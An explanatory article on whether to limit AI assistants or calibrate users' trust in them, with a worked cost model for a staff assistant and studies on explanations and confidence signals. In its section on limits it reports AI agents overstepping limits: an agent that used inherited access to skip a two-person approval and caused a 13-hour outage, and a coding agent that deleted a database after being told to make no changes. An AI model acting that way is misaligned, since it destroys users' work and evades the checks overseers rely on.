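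The argument for limits is that they protect people who misjudge when to trust a system or haven't learned when to trust it. A speed cap, for example, works the first time someone drives the car. Changing people's trust takes longer, and most of the confidence signals and warnings that researchers have tested did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Limits also have drawbacks. They block some uses that would have gone well, and designers can set them sensibly only if they know where the system fails. They can also create false trust, since people may assume that whatever the system permits is safe.

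Companies often impose limits only after something has gone wrong, and the limits can be crude. Wang and colleagues describe how Figma switched off an entire design tool after it repeatedly reproduced Apple's weather app, and how Microsoft limited the length of Bing chats after one included a declaration of love. These measures also restricted people whose requests had caused no trouble.

A required check is less restrictive, but people can end up approving everything without reading it. An agent may also bypass the check. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, so it could skip the two-person approval normally required for changes to live systems. It then took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

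Telling an agent not to do something also does not limit what it can do. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database although its user had told it to make no changes. The instruction was text for the model to interpret, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. Withholding that permission would have prevented the deletion whether or not the model followed the instruction.

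The case for changing users' trust is that they know things designers don't. An employee knows whether a calculation is for a rough plan or for someone's final salary, and can be careful with tasks that nobody thought to restrict. But organisations should not expect a warning to transfer responsibility to the user. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

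Limits therefore suit actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, especially those a program can easily recognise, such as deleting a database. Many ordinary requests fit no clear category, and for these the only practical protection may be for users to know better when to trust the assistant.

### A staff assistant, step by step

Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 requests a month to an assistant that summarises documents, does calculations and answers legal questions. The company tests 200 answers of each kind and estimates all losses in minutes of work.

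| Task | Requests a month | Wrong in 200 tests | Cost of acting on an error | Cost of a check | Average cost without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 600 | 10 (5%) | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Calculations | 300 | 4 (2%) | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Legal questions | 100 | 50 (25%) | 200 | 20 | 50 |

If checks catch every error, staff should check calculations and legal answers but not summaries. Checking and errors would then take up 2,450 minutes a month, compared with 3,950 if staff checked everything and 5,600 if they checked nothing. Staff should check the calculations rather than the summaries even though they should trust the calculations more, because calculations are quick to check and errors in them waste a lot of time.

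The measured error rates for summaries and legal questions are clear enough to act on, but the rate for calculations is not. The assistant made 4 errors in 200 calculations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, and checking is worthwhile only above 1 per cent. Marking 200 legal answers at 20 minutes each would also take a lawyer about 67 hours, which is more than the recommended checks save in a month (about 53 hours, compared with no checks). The test answers must resemble real requests too, and an average error rate of 25 per cent could include one kind of legal question that the assistant nearly always gets right.

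The best signal to show users alongside an AI's answer may differ by task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered logic questions from an American law-school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, those who also saw probabilities scored 47 per cent, and those who also saw explanations written by a language model scored 72.5 per cent. The reported statistics imply only about 20 people per group, and even the group with explanations answered correctly on fewer than half of the questions the AI got wrong.

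Explanations had the opposite effect in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), where people checked AI-generated answers against documents. With a language model's explanation, they decided quickly but relied on it too much and were less accurate. With relevant passages instead of the full document, they worked faster and did about as well. The effects probably differ because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to test an explanation, while a claim about a long document does not. The company could therefore show source passages beside summaries, the formula beside each calculation, and the relevant law beside legal answers. Legal answers would still go to a lawyer.

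A program could label each request and display the error rate before the answer appears, so that staff see it before a fluent reply persuades them. As the earlier label calculation showed, this works only if the labels are accurate enough. If the program mistook a fifth of legal questions for summaries, 20 a month would go unchecked and each would use up an average of 50 minutes instead of 20, raising the monthly total from 2,450 to 3,050 minutes. A request such as "Summarise this contract and tell me if we can end it early" belongs to both categories, so the program should give it the legal label.

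Staff could be taught to recognise risky tasks themselves, which would avoid the program's mistakes, but they would make some of their own. When Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people a model's weaknesses, 18 became better at predicting its failures. But the group's predictions got worse on four subjects, apparently because people applied the lessons to questions where the lessons did not fit. The test had only 20 questions, so each decline may come from just one or two of them.

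The company cannot depend on complaints to learn of the assistant's errors. At the error rates in the table, staff would receive 61 wrong answers a month. In the conversations Potts and Sudhof studied, only 12 per cent of failures were plainly visible. If staff objected openly to the same share of wrong answers, the company would learn of about seven a month.

Experts could instead check 20 random answers of each kind every month. An employee who asks ten questions would then have fewer than one answer checked on average, so the company should share everyone's results. But a sample of 20 summaries is so small that it would contain no errors in about one month in three, and staff might conclude that the assistant had stopped making them.

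The company could test the design by randomly giving half its staff the labels and comparing how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. The three tasks alone are a poor test of resolution, because legal questions are both the riskiest and the ones the assistant answers least reliably. Staff who were cautious about anything legal would seem to know where the assistant errs. The test should also include a low-risk task that the assistant often gets wrong and a high-risk one that it handles well.

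The company would have to test people using the assistant, not just the assistant. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial with 1,298 members of the public in which language models alone identified relevant medical conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and did no better than people using their usual resources.

The company should repeat its tests after each update. An update could reduce the error rate on legal questions from 25 to 10 per cent and raise the rate on summaries from 5 to 7.5 per cent. Staff would still get 61 wrong answers a month, so a monitor of overall accuracy would show no change. But the displayed rates would be wrong for both tasks, and a lawyer's check would now only break even. If the provider allows it, the company should keep using the old version until it has tested the new one. Otherwise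 it should remove the old error rates as soon as the model changes, which it can do only if someone tells it about the change.
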